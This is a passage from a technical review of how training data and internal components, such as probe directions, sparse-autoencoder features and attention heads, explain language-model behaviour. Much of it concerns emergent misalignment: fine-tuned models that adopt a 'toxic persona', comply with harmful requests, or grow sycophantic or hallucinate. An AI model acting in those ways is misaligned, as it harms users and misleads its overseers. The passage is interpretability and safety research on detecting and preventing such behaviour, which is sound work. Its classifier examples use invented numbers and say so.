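| Internal direction | 5.1 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 6.4 | 6.3 | 1.7 |
| Language-model judge of toxicity | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 4.6 | 3.7 |

With 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, the direction gave the best result for both kinds of change. The top-ranked pairs were mostly harmful requests in which the accepted response complied and the rejected one refused, so they could plausibly teach the behaviour. The direction did less well with fewer pairs. The judge and LESS both beat it when 3,000 pairs were deleted, and switching its top 12,000 worked worse than switching a random 12,000.

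Switching labels on the pairs selected using the direction lowered the rate from 7.6% to 1.7%. Switching labels on 30,000 random pairs lowered it to 5.0%, so nearly half of the fall doesn't depend on which pairs were selected. Compared with its own random control, deletion lowered the rate by 3.8 percentage points and switching by 3.3, though switching had the larger proportional effect (67% against 57%).

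The reported intervals cover variation between prompts but not variation between training runs, which may be substantial. Deleting 12,000 random pairs gave a rate 1.5 points higher than deleting 30,000 random pairs, with no obvious explanation except chance. Deleting 30,000 pairs chosen using the direction and deleting 30,000 chosen using the text judge gave rates only about 0.8 points apart.

Ranking the whole dataset with the direction cost about $30 in computing time, compared with $320 for LESS and $500 for the judge. These figures exclude the search for the 150 prompts, in which both models wrote 100 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, with and without a formatting instruction. LESS used the same 150 prompts, so it shares that cost, but the judge didn't need them.

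Twenty language models had generated the training responses. For each ranking, Xiao and Aranguri also identified the four models whose accepted responses were most overrepresented in the top 3,000. Removing every pair that involved the direction's four models lowered the rate to 2.3%, and a variant of the direction method lowered it to 1.2%. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, an account of the same study from the company where Aranguri works, notes that each ranking produced a different set of four models. Yet removing any of these sets cut the rate by more than half. The direction's four models had generated at least a quarter of the accepted responses, so a fair control would remove a similar amount of data from other models.

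### Influence on a concept

Xiao and Aranguri's score uses no gradients, so it doesn't estimate what training on a pair would do to the parameters. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, start from the influence function instead and replace the output it normally explains with the activity along a direction $v$. Let $a_\ell(x)$ be the activations at layer $\ell$ on a test input $x$. With the sign chosen so that a positive score forecasts more activity when training example $z$ gets more weight, the score is

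$$\mathcal I_v(z)=-\nabla_\theta\big(v\cdot a_\ell(x)\big)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\ell_z.$$

Ordinary influence functions tend to rank training examples highly for sharing words with the test output. Using an internal direction, which can come from a probe or a sparse-autoencoder feature, is meant to avoid this.

Kowal and colleagues then simplify the formula in two steps. They first replace the curvature $H$ with the identity matrix. They also drop the terms that translate changes in activations into changes in parameters. What remains is roughly

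$$v\cdot\big[a(x_z,y_z)-a(x_z,y'_z)\big],$$

where $x_z$ is the training prompt, $y_z$ the training response and $y'_z$ the response the model would have written itself. Except for the scaling, this is Xiao and Aranguri's score with the model's own response in place of the rejected one. A still simpler version, the vector filter, leaves out $y'_z$ and uses only $v\cdot a(x_z,y_z)$. On 1,000 examples the vector filter took 57 seconds, the difference took 142 and the full score took 1,170, not counting the time needed to estimate the curvature.

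To compare the methods, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets, each half harmless and half flawed. The flawed halves contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or wrong answers to maths problems. Training on such data can cause emergent misalignment, so a judge model scored how "evil" the fine-tuned model's answers to unrelated questions were. The researchers ranked the training examples with each method, deleted the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked ones, and retrained the model on the rest.

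Deleting the highest-ranked examples substantially reduced the trait, and the full score did better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Training on only the top 10% to 20% could make the model more "evil" than training on everything. For insecure code, the "evil" score rose from about 1 with the full dataset to about 10 with the selected part. In the same test for sycophancy, though, the simpler difference did better than the full score on opinions and medical advice.

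On the maths dataset, the vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the flawed answers, and the difference became less reliable, while the gradient-based scores still worked. A wrong sum doesn't look "evil", so a method that compares activations has little to match. The two fast methods therefore seem to depend on the training text resembling the behaviour.

The vector filter did best on OpenAssistant, a real collection of conversations that includes some toxic ones. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all of it raised the "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 and a measure of instruction-following from 38 to 67. Fine-tuning on only the 5% that the filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an "evil" score of 0.8. Any small subset changes a model less, so the right comparison is fine-tuning on a random 5%.

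### Influence on a simple rule

*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* replaces the single direction with a weighted sum of 75 sparse-autoencoder features. The study concerns refusals by Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model. It records the features' activity on $n$ prompts in a matrix $X$, and the log-probability of the words "I can't" on each prompt in a vector $Y$. Ridge regression then gives a weight for each feature:

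$$W=U^{-1}X^{\top}Y,\qquad U=X^{\top}X+\lambda I.$$

For each of 200 fine-tuning examples, the study takes one training step on that example alone and measures how $X$ and $Y$ change. The weights then change by approximately

$$\Delta W\approx U^{-1}\Big[X^{\top}(\Delta Y-\Delta X\,W)+\Delta X^{\top}(Y-XW)\Big],$$

where $Y-XW$ is the rule's error on each prompt before the training step. The terms with $\Delta X$ cover changes in how the model represents the prompts, and the term with $\Delta Y$ covers changes in how readily it refuses them. For a feature that responds to requests to characterise religious and ethnic groups, examples of refusal and examples of harmless help changed the activity about equally. The refusals had a larger effect on the feature's weight because they changed $Y$ more.

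The rule approximates the model poorly. On a set of harmful prompts, it predicted whether the model would refuse with 67.3% accuracy, while always guessing the more common answer would score 62.6%. The corresponding figures were 63.9% and 50.0% on a balanced set, and 69.6% and 68.0% on a mix of harmful and harmless prompts. Individual weights can also be misleading. The feature with the largest positive weight should predict refusal, but it was slightly more active on prompts that the model was less likely to refuse. The study attributes this to the regression using that feature to offset others.

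Even so, the rule can help find training examples with odd side effects. One example, a refusal to write a violent story, also shifted the weights of features for religious groups and copyright. The study flagged examples that mainly affected features unrelated to their content, removed some, and fine-tuned the model again. A judge model then checked the responses to 200 prompts, half of them harmful.

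| Model | Correct responses | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 85.0% | 74% |
| Fine-tuned on all 200 examples | 79.5% | 97% |
| Flagged examples removed automatically | 80.0% | 96% |
| Flagged examples removed after human review | 84.0% | 96% |

The gain of 4.5 points came only with human review and was equal to nine prompts. Most of it came from fewer refusals of harmless requests. If the reviewers removed more refusals than helpful answers, the model would refuse less often regardless of what the features had shown. Removing a matched random set of examples would test this, but the study did not do so, and it used only one training seed. The study calls the result preliminary for these reasons.

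### What successful filtering supports

Let $S_v$ be the set of training examples that a direction $v$ picks out. If a keyword search had returned the same set, retraining without it from the same seed would have produced the same model. So the retraining result can support the claim that the examples in $S_v$ taught the behaviour, but it can't show that the model uses $v$ to produce that behaviour.

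Suppose a researcher records a head's activity on a review with "3/10" and on the same review with "8/10", and takes the difference as a direction. The researcher then ranks the training reviews by their activity along this direction, deletes the top 300 and retrains the model. The margin for "negative" falls by 1.5, compared with 0.1 after deleting 300 random reviews. If 290 of the top 300 contain "3/10", a text search for that rating would have worked nearly as well. The head may respond to low ratings without affecting the predicted label, and the direction would still find the right reviews.

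Steering does not close this gap. Xiao and Aranguri used the same direction to find the data and to produce the behaviour by adding it to the model, but both results could follow from how they built it. The direction is the difference between complying and refusing, measured on the text of the responses. Comparing it with training pairs will find pairs that reward complying, and adding it to the activations will make complying more likely. Neither result shows that DPO changed the model's behaviour by increasing activity along that direction. DPO might, for example, have changed how an earlier layer processes formatting instructions.

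The score doesn't measure that change either, since all its activations come from the model before DPO. Xiao and Aranguri also tried taking the new response's activations from the model after DPO. That version produced harmful responses 19% of the time, compared with 29% for the original, which they kept.

Failed filtering is just as hard to interpret. If deleting the examples the direction ranks highest doesn't change the model's behaviour, the direction may still play a role, because the model can learn the same behaviour from other data, as the attempts to filter OLMo 3's fine-tuning data suggested.

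### Comparisons that could separate topic from mechanism

A direction that selects examples by topic alone should be replaceable by something else that recognises the topic. Four comparisons would test this.

| Comparison | Expected result if topic is enough | Expected result if the direction adds information |
|---|---|---|
| Rank the data with a text-only judge that has a full description of the behaviour | The judge's deletions work as well | The direction's deletions work better |
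| Rank with directions from layers where steering has little effect | They work as well | They work less well |
| Rank with a direction from an unrelated model | It works as well | It works less well |
| Among examples the judge scores alike, delete those the direction ranks high or those it ranks low | Both deletions have the same effect | Deleting the high-ranked ones has more effect |

Xiao and Aranguri's toxicity judge, which reads only the text, is a version of the first comparison. With 30,000 deletions, it achieved about 80% of the direction's improvement over random choice. For switching, it achieved 37%, while a second judge that also considered whether the response followed instructions achieved 74%. Judges that read only the text can therefore match much of the direction's improvement. Neither judge was given a description of the behaviour itself, so a better prompt might close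 the remaining gap.

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) describe a case where a text judge failed to identify the training examples that most affected misalignment. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, which made about 45% of its answers to other questions misaligned. They then deleted 20% of the examples and retrained 12 times for each condition. Deleting the examples that EK-FAC ranked as most influential lowered the rate to about 40%, and deleting the least influential raised it to almost 55%. Deleting examples based on rankings from WildGuard, a classifier that judges harmfulness from the text, had little effect in either direction.

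All of the examples were bad advice on one subject, so their topic couldn't distinguish the influential ones from the rest. When half the advice was good, WildGuard identified the bad half almost perfectly, and deleting the examples it picked did change the misalignment rate. A dataset with a single topic is therefore a much stricter test than one in which the harmful examples stand out. EK-FAC uses gradients and no internal direction, so this result doesn't show that using one would have succeeded where WildGuard failed.

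**Other layers.** Xiao and Aranguri chose layer 20 because, among layers 16 to 26, steering worked best at 19 and 20. They didn't retrain with rankings from the other layers. If retraining with rankings from layers where steering is weak removed the behaviour just as well, a direction's ability to find data would not depend on its ability to steer. But the residual stream carries information forward, so the same topic may be readable at many layers. Equal results would show that a readable topic is enough to find the data, but not whether the model uses the information at layer 20.

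A ranking that depends only on the text should transfer between models, but Paulo and colleagues' gradient rankings transferred only partly. Rankings computed on Qwen and Llama models were generally less effective for filtering OLMo's data than OLMo's own. On car advice, most models' rankings had correlations of 0.3 to 0.6, and on the other two subjects some correlations were negative. Two seeds of the same model gave 0.75 to 0.85. So which examples matter depends partly on the model, and a direction taken from that model could in principle capture this. Some of the difference may only reflect how strongly a model learns from an example. Training on the least influential 20% also reduced the bad career advice, from about 95% of answers to just under 80%.

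The last comparison, between examples with equal judge scores, is the most direct because it keeps the visible content as similar as possible. In OLMo 2, a researcher could take harmful requests where the accepted response complies, sort them by cosine, and delete the top half in one training condition and the bottom half in another. This adds only those two conditions, plus the repeated runs needed to average out seed noise.

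It also helps to measure related behaviours that should stay the same if the explanation is right. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) removed data associated with one formatting habit at a time, such as bold text, emoji or tables, from a DPO run, then counted all of these habits in the retrained model's output. When they used a linear probe for one habit to choose which tokens to filter, the other habits declined as well. They conclude that the probe was detecting style in general. Someone who had measured only bold text would have seen it fall as predicted and wrongly concluded that the direction was specific to bold text. Filtering with sparse-autoencoder features was more specific but reduced the formatting less.

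The evidence is thinner for a single prediction. Xiao and Aranguri's formula works with one prompt, but their results come from an average over 150. A variant that scored each pair by its best match with any one of the 150 vectors did worse after 30,000 deletions, at 4.5% against 2.9%, though about equally well after switching. Bhalla and colleagues used the difference in features between accepted and rejected responses to predict how DPO would change a model's responses. Their predictions accounted for 90% of the variation for features across the dataset, but 58% for particular kinds of prompt. A direction built from one output may therefore give a noisy ranking, so before retraining it is worth checking that a few rewordings of the prompt produce a similar list.

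A direction could pass all these comparisons even if the data doesn't affect the model's behaviour through it. The direction would contain information about which examples matter that isn't apparent from the text, but the trained model might produce the behaviour through a different mechanism. Testing this requires changing the direction itself and measuring how much of the data's effect remains.

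## Whether the training data acts through the named component

Deleting 300 training reviews and ablating one attention head could each lower a classifier's margin even if the reviews had changed a different head. The two results therefore don't establish a combined explanation, in which the reviews raised the margin through the ablated head. Causal mediation analysis can measure how much of the reviews' effect the head mediates, as it did for changes to the input.

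### Direct and indirect effects of training data

Let $m(d,c)$ be the margin on the chosen input when model $d$ runs with the named component's activity taken from model $c$. Model 1 is the original and model 0 is the one retrained without the named data. The total effect of the data then splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{m(1,1)-m(0,0)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{m(1,1)-m(1,0)}_{\text{indirect}}+\underbrace{m(1,0)-m(0,0)}_{\text{direct}}.$$

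Removing the training data measures only its total effect on the prediction. The indirect effect, which acts through the component, is how much the original model's prediction weakens when the component is set to the activity it has without the data. The direct effect is the difference the data still makes when the component is held at that activity. *MediEncoder* (2026) applies the same method to treatments in general, comparing outcomes under one treatment while the mediator takes the value it would have under the other.

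### The four-cell design

In a simpler test, the researcher keeps the two models separate, ablates the head in each, and compares four margins. The margins here are invented.

| | Head intact | Head ablated | Effect of the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Retrained model | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Effect of the data | 1.3 | 0.1 | |

The 300 reviews add 1.3 to the margin with the head intact, but only 0.1 with it ablated. We would expect this if the reviews acted through the head, because an ablated head can't pass on any changes made to it in training.

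The ablation has to set the head's output to the same value in both models. Suppose the head's average output is 4 in the original model and 1 in the retrained one, and each unit of output adds 0.3 to the margin. If the researcher replaces the head's output with its average in each model, most of the change that the data caused remains. The ablated margins would be 1.7 and 0.7, and the data would seem to have a direct effect of 1.0.

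An ablation that merely destroys the output would also give the pattern in the table. If it damages the model so badly that every review gets a margin between 0.4 and 0.5, no training data can make much difference afterwards, whichever component the data changed. Three checks can expose this:

- Other inputs should still get varied margins after the ablation, with clearly positive and clearly negative reviews far apart.
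- Other causes should keep their effects. If deleting some unrelated training data lowers the margin by 0.4 with the head intact, it should lower it by about 0.4 with the head ablated.
- Ablating a random head of similar importance should leave the effect of the 300 reviews near 1.3.

We also need to retrain models without 300 random reviews. In these models, the head's effect should stay near 1.5. We calculate the head's effect as the difference between two cells from the same model, so any difference between training runs that shifts the whole margin cancels out.

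### Patching between the two models

The four cells can't show whether the data changed the head's output, the strength of later layers' response to it, or both. If the head's contribution is the product of the two, any of these changes can produce the four margins above. Swapping the head's activity between the models distinguishes them.

| What the data changed | Head's contribution, original | Head's contribution, retrained | Original model with the retrained head's activity | Retrained model with the original head's activity |
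|---|---|---|---|---|
| The head's output | 5 × 0.3 | 1 × 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| The later layers' response | 5 × 0.3 | 5 × 0.06 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Both | 5 × 0.3 | 2 × 0.15 | 1.1 | 1.15 |

In the top row, the indirect effect is 2.0 − 0.8 = 1.2, almost all of the total effect. In the middle row, it is zero because the head would have signalled the low rating even without the 300 reviews, which instead trained later layers to respond to that signal by answering "negative". The data's effect still depends on the head, but it would be false to explain it by saying that the reviews shaped the head's activity. In the bottom row, the two patches give different indirect effects, 0.9 and 0.45, because the head's output matters more when later layers respond strongly to it. A researcher should therefore report both directions.

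Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues introduced this method, which they called cross-model activation patching, in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024). They gave the language model Llama-7B short texts that put objects in seven labelled boxes, then asked what one box contained. Llama-7B answered 66% of the questions correctly. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic answered 82% correctly, although that data had nothing to do with boxes.

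Prakash and colleagues found a circuit of 72 attention heads that alone matched the accuracy of the full Llama-7B model. The same heads reached 73% and 72% accuracy in the two fine-tuned models, so fine-tuning had mostly kept the circuit. They then ran the base and fine-tuned models on the same text and copied the activity of one group of heads at a time from the fine-tuned models into the base model. Copying the heads that fetch the object's name raised the base model's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models. Copying the heads that pass along the object's position also raised it substantially.

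This is good evidence that the benefit of fine-tuning reaches the answer through those heads. But the name-fetching heads come last in the circuit, so their activity includes any improvement made earlier, and the patch doesn't show that fine-tuning changed the heads' own parameters. The patch also tests only whether the heads' activity is sufficient for the gain. Patching the base model's activity into the fine-tuned models would test whether the gain needs those heads. Prakash and colleagues compared models with and without the whole fine-tuning dataset and measured accuracy over many texts, so the result doesn't link particular training examples to one answer.

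The patch worked because the fine-tuned models still represented the objects the way the base model did, which Prakash and colleagues did not assume. A patch between models trained from different seeds could fail even if the data acted through the component, so both runs should start from the same parameters.

### Persona features

Much of the research on whether training data acts through a particular component concerns emergent misalignment. These studies measure it across many prompts, so they show how well tests of mediation work but don't explain any single output.

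Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice or insecure code and used a sparse autoencoder to compare its activity before and after (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). Out of 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity rose most on 44 test prompts, then steered the original model with each. Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest, which they call the toxic persona, responds to speech by morally questionable characters. Raising its activity made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and lowering it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models.

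We can read these experiments as most of a four-cell design that crosses the training data (bad or correct) with the feature (intact or suppressed). The experiments test the model fine-tuned on bad data both with the feature intact and with it suppressed. Models fine-tuned on correct data are hardly ever misaligned, so suppressing the feature in them could change little. The data's effect on misalignment therefore shrinks when the feature is suppressed, as mediation predicts.

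They lowered each feature using the strongest steering that kept incoherent answers at or below 10%. This can push the feature well below its level before fine-tuning, and a strong enough push towards good behaviour could suppress misalignment that arose by another route. Returning the feature to exactly its earlier level would be a fairer test.

Another result suggests that the training data doesn't act through this feature alone. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad data, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active at 5% bad data, but measured misalignment was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. Either the feature has to pass a threshold, or the behaviour also needs something else that more bad data supplies. Wang and colleagues also report evidence, which they call suggestive, that different features mediate specific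 behaviours.

In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on bad medical advice and computed a direction from the difference between its average activity on misaligned and aligned responses. Projecting that direction out of the finished model, instead of pushing against it, lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%, with coherence about unchanged. Removing a random direction left the rate near 22%, and removing the corresponding direction from a model trained on insecure code didn't help either.

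The same model fine-tuned on good medical advice gave misaligned answers 1.0% of the time. The fourth condition, that model with the direction removed, is missing, but its rate is therefore probably close to zero. If so, the bad advice adds about 20 percentage points with the direction present and about 9 without it, so slightly more than half of its effect depends on the direction. Given the random control and the stable coherence, the ablation probably did not lower the rate merely by damaging the model. When Drake and Eberstadt removed the direction at every layer, the rate fell to 3.1%, but coherence also fell, so this larger drop in misaligned answers is harder to interpret.

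### Blocking a direction during training

A researcher can also remove a direction throughout fine-tuning, then restore it and test the model. If the data would have acted through that direction, the behaviour may not develop. But removing the direction also changes what the model learns, since training may lower the loss through a different change instead.

Blocking the direction during training can mislead in two ways, because the model may learn a new route. If the new route doesn't produce the behaviour, the result shows that the old route had to be available during learning, but not how much the finished, unblocked model relies on it. If the new route does produce the behaviour, it acts like a silent backup learned during training, and the direction will look irrelevant even if the original model used it.

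Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, is the best-known method of this kind. Researchers choose directions by interpreting sparse-autoencoder features or principal components, the directions along which the model's activity varies most. They project the chosen directions out during fine-tuning, then test the model without the projection. Drake and Eberstadt report that the method reduced misalignment from training on insecure code roughly tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with principal components, and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B.

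The method shows that training can be diverted from the harmful generalisation. By itself, it doesn't show that the blocked directions mediate that generalisation in a normally fine-tuned model. To show that, the researcher would have to remove the same directions after normal fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt's own version blocked a single direction while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code. With one training seed, the misalignment rate was 1.6%, compared with 4.4% when they blocked a random direction and 4.75% with no block.

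Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested the same directions during and after training. Nadaf found these directions in Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read identical responses after two different instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious, and Nadaf recorded the main differences in its activity. The table compares this experiment with two others.

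| Experiment | Misalignment or target behaviour, no block | Blocked during training | Removed from the finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadaf, harmful advice | 27.7% | 0.0% | Falls by 36% of its value |
| Drake and Eberstadt, bad medical advice | 21.4% | – | 9.8% |
| *Learning from Negative Examples*, unwanted behaviour | 88% | 0% | 88% |

In Nadaf's experiment, blocking a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%, and removing one from the finished model had almost no effect. The subspace therefore mattered much more while the behaviour was forming than afterwards. Nadaf notes that the remaining misalignment could come from other routes or from a weaker intervention at test time.

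The fall to 0.0% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the blocked model also stopped giving the bad advice it was trained to give, and its score for that narrow behaviour fell from 0.902 to 0.000. The block may have stopped the model from learning much from the training data, which would prevent misalignment whether or not the data acts through the named component. Nadaf cautions that both scores come from the same judgement of alignment, so they aren't independent. The random subspace also wasn't matched for how much of the model's activity it carried.

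*Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) reports an even sharper contrast. Setting four features to zero during generation left the unwanted behaviour at 88%, while fine-tuning with the same features set to zero reduced it to 0%. The study attributes this to redundant circuits that compensate during generation. That may be right, but zeroing the features in the finished model didn't remove the behaviour, so the training result can't show that they carried it there. The comparison also needs a control that gets the same fine-tuning with no features blocked, since further fine-tuning can remove a behaviour on its own.

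Blocking a direction removes both the role it had before fine-tuning and whatever the data added to it, but mediation concerns only what the data added. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) addresses this problem by intervening on the weight gradients, which leaves the concept available to the model. But when Nadaf stopped two sets of weight matrices from changing along the persona subspace, misalignment hardly changed (26.6% compared with 26.7%). Training could still change how earlier computation affected activity in the subspace, so preventing one kind of parameter change doesn't hold that activity fixed.

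### Persona vectors and preventative steering

Preventative steering adds the direction for a trait during fine-tuning instead of blocking it. Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed the method in 2025 along with persona vectors, which are directions for traits such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a persona vector as the difference in average activity between responses that show a trait and responses that don't. The researcher adds the vector during fine-tuning and stops adding it afterwards. Since the vector already supplies activity that would help the model fit the data, fine-tuning doesn't need to change the parameters as much to produce that activity.

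Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested this independently on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. Ordinary fine-tuning on data that showed a trait raised the trait's expression to between 89% and 100%. The table shows expression after fine-tuning with the strongest preventative steering they tried.

| Trait | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
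|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 59.8% | 27.9% | 76.4% |
| Hallucination | 77.3% | 94.6% | 70.0% |

If the data had acted only through the vector, and steering had fully replaced what the data would have added, the trait should have almost disappeared. It didn't, so some of the effect probably took other routes, or the steering supplied the wrong amount. Mediation could explain the falls that did occur, but so could general interference with training, and Tang and colleagues did not include a random vector to help tell the two apart. Each result comes from one run.

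Steering with the hallucination vector also lowered the success rate of harmful requests on Qwen2.5-7B from 72.3% to 4.4%, a much larger change than it made to hallucination. Tang and colleagues suggest that persona vectors may be partly entangled with refusal. A researcher who measured only refusal could wrongly conclude that the hallucination data had weakened refusal through a component specific to hallucination.

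Drake and Eberstadt show most clearly that training can counteract an intervention. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on bad medical advice while steering it away from the misaligned persona. When they tested the models without steering, misalignment had risen from 24.2% to 49.7% on average over three seeds. Steering in random directions gave 15.5% to 19.4%. They think the optimiser compensated by building the persona into the parameters more strongly, with no steering to oppose it at test time.

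This result would count against the persona's role in a simple necessity test, because opposing the persona made the behaviour more common. Drake and Eberstadt conclude instead that the compensation shows the persona is involved. The random controls do show that this direction is special. But the experiment can't measure how much of the data's effect acts through the persona in normal training, because most of the extra misalignment arose in response to the steering. Measuring that share requires training the model normally and intervening afterwards.

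### Adding the input

If training on the 300 reviews made the head carry the effect of "3/10", deleting the rating should change the prediction less when either those reviews are left out of training or the head is removed. The researcher can check this by running an edited review through the same four cells. The numbers below continue the invented example and include a control edit, which deletes a complaint about the film's slow first hour.

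| Model | Head | Full review | Without "3/10" | Effect of deleting "3/10" | Effect of deleting the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Intact | 2.0 | 0.6 | −1.4 | −0.3 |
| Original | Ablated | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Retrained | Intact | 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Retrained | Ablated | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 | −0.3 |

Deleting the rating has a large effect only when both the training reviews and the head are present. The training reviews add 1.3 to the margin when the review includes its rating, but only 0.1 when the rating is deleted. The complaint has the same effect in every row, so the ablation hasn't made the model insensitive to its input in general.

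A different pattern would show which link is wrong. If deleting "3/10" still lowered the margin by 1.4 with the head ablated, the rating would reach the output by another route. If the deletion still had that effect in the retrained model, the classifier would have learned about ratings from other data. Patching can then test the direction of the effect, for example by copying the head's activity from the original model into the retrained one, once from a run on the full review and once from a run on the edited review. If the explanation is right, only the activity from the full review should raise the margin by much.

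### The nearest thing to a whole chain

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, connected more of these steps than the other studies. In four open language models, they found features that became more active after harmful fine-tuning, and used steering to check that some of them could cause misalignment. Raising one feature in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of its answers misaligned. They then searched a million web documents for the ones that activated each feature most, and fine-tuned the models on those documents.

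Fine-tuning on a feature's top 1,000 documents made that feature more active in 21 of 23 cases, and making the feature more active by steering could cause misalignment. But training on the documents didn't reliably cause misalignment, even after the researchers cleaned them up and matched them with suitable prompts. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. Fine-tuning may have raised the feature's activity too little, or the loss of coherence may have hidden its effect. In either case, the first two results don't establish that the training data causes misalignment through the feature.

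Training on new question-and-answer pairs that another language model wrote from the same documents worked better. It made 10.4% of Gemma 3's answers misaligned, compared with 4.0% for pairs written from random documents, so the content had an effect beyond that of the format. To test whether the content acted through the feature, the researchers could return the feature to its normal level in both fine-tuned models, which would complete the four cells.

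The documents came from a public collection that stands in for the models' undisclosed training data, so the study can't show which documents originally taught the features. It also measured average behaviour. None of the studies discussed here removes training data, edits the input and intervenes on the component for the same prediction, although such a study may exist. Computing power isn't the main obstacle for a small classifier, because a removal test already produces the retrained models and their random controls, and every other cell takes only one more run of a model the researcher already has.

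## When the data, input and component tests disagree

Suppose a researcher runs all three tests on the review that ends in "3/10", which has a margin of 2.0. Deleting the 300 rated reviews and retraining lowers the margin by only 0.1, deleting the rating from the review lowers it by 1.4, and patching the head lowers it by 0.9. Each test measures the effect of a different change, so the results can conflict even when all three are correct.

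### Why correct tests can conflict

Let $m(\theta,x)$ be the margin that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to input $x$. The three effects are

$$\begin{aligned}E_{\text{data}}&=m(\theta_{D\setminus S},\,x)-m(\theta_D,\,x),\\ E_{\text{input}}&=m(\theta_D,\,x')-m(\theta_D,\,x),\\ E_{\text{component}}&=m(\theta_D,\,x;\,C\leftarrow a)-m(\theta_D,\,x),\end{aligned}$$

where $S$ is the deleted training data, $x'$ the edited input and $a$ the replacement activity for component $C$. The only term they share is the original margin. Edits and ablations change what happens inside the model that made the prediction. A removal test compares that model with another one, whose parameters could all adapt to the missing data.

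The three tests can disagree even for a model with one weight. Suppose the model outputs $wx$, and we fit $w$ by least squares to ten identical examples with input 1 and target 1. The fitted weight is 1, so the model outputs 1 for an input of 1. If we delete five examples and retrain, the weight and the output stay the same. If we set the input or the weight to zero, the output falls to 0. None of these results involves noise or approximation. The model used both the input and the weight, and it would have learned the same weight without the five deleted examples.

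The tests can also disagree because a cause may have a substitute at one level but not at the others. After removing training examples, the model can still learn the same behaviour from the remaining data. After an input edit, the rest of the text can still support the same label. During an ablation, later components can compensate for the missing one.

Li and colleagues distinguish specification mismatch, a conflict between different counterfactual questions, from approximation error, in which a method estimates the right quantity badly. If two estimates of the same quantity disagree, at least one must be wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Influence functions can give poor estimates of the effects of large deletions. If the researcher used one instead of retraining without the 300 reviews, a conflict with the other two tests might only mean that the estimate was poor.

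### Six patterns of conflict

Three pass-or-fail tests can disagree in six ways. In the table, a test passes if the margin falls by at least the predicted amount and by more than it does under the random controls.

| Data removal | Input edit | Ablation | Competing readings | Experiment that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | Passes | Other data taught the same mechanism, or the retrained model reaches the label by another route | Repeat the edit and the ablation in the retrained model |
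| Passes | Passes | Fails | The explanation names the wrong component, or later components compensate for it | Patch whole layers with activity from the edited review, then ablate the named component with later ones frozen |
| Fails | Passes | Fails | The explanation names the wrong data and component, or both have substitutes | Trace the edit's effect through the layers, then remove each named cause together with its suspected substitute |
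| Passes | Fails | Passes | The data and component favour "negative" whatever the rating, or another cue can replace the rating | Repeat the removal and ablation on unrated reviews, and delete the rating together with the suspected cue |
| Passes | Fails | Fails | The deletion changed the model in general, or the data taught it to use another part of this review | Measure unrelated reviews, and edit other parts of this review in both models |
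| Fails | Fails | Passes | The component supports "negative" on most reviews, or the ablation created an unnatural state | Ablate the component on unrelated reviews, and repeat the test with a matched patch |

The opening example has the pattern in the top row, where ablation passes and data removal fails. The researcher already has the retrained model, so the follow-up takes only a few more runs. Suppose deleting "3/10" lowers the retrained model's margin by 1.3, and patching the head lowers it by 0.8. The retrained model still learned to use ratings, perhaps from reviews with "2/10" or "three stars". The claims about the input and the head still hold, but the claim about the data was too narrow. A new removal test could delete every review with a low rating.

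Now suppose neither change affects the retrained model's margin, which stays at 1.9. That model doesn't use the rating and must be predicting "negative" because of something else, such as the complaint about the slow first hour. In this case the 300 reviews did teach the original model to use the rating, even though the label didn't depend on them. The failed removal test alone can't distinguish these two situations.

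If removal and the edit pass but ablation fails, it helps to patch a larger part of the model first. Suppose patching the head has an effect of −0.1, but patching its whole attention layer with activity from the review without "3/10" has an effect of −1.1. Other heads in that layer then carry most of the rating's effect, and the explanation probably names the wrong head. If patching the whole layer also has a small effect, the researcher can patch the head again with later components frozen. A large fall would show that later components compensate, but not whether they are backups or counterweights.

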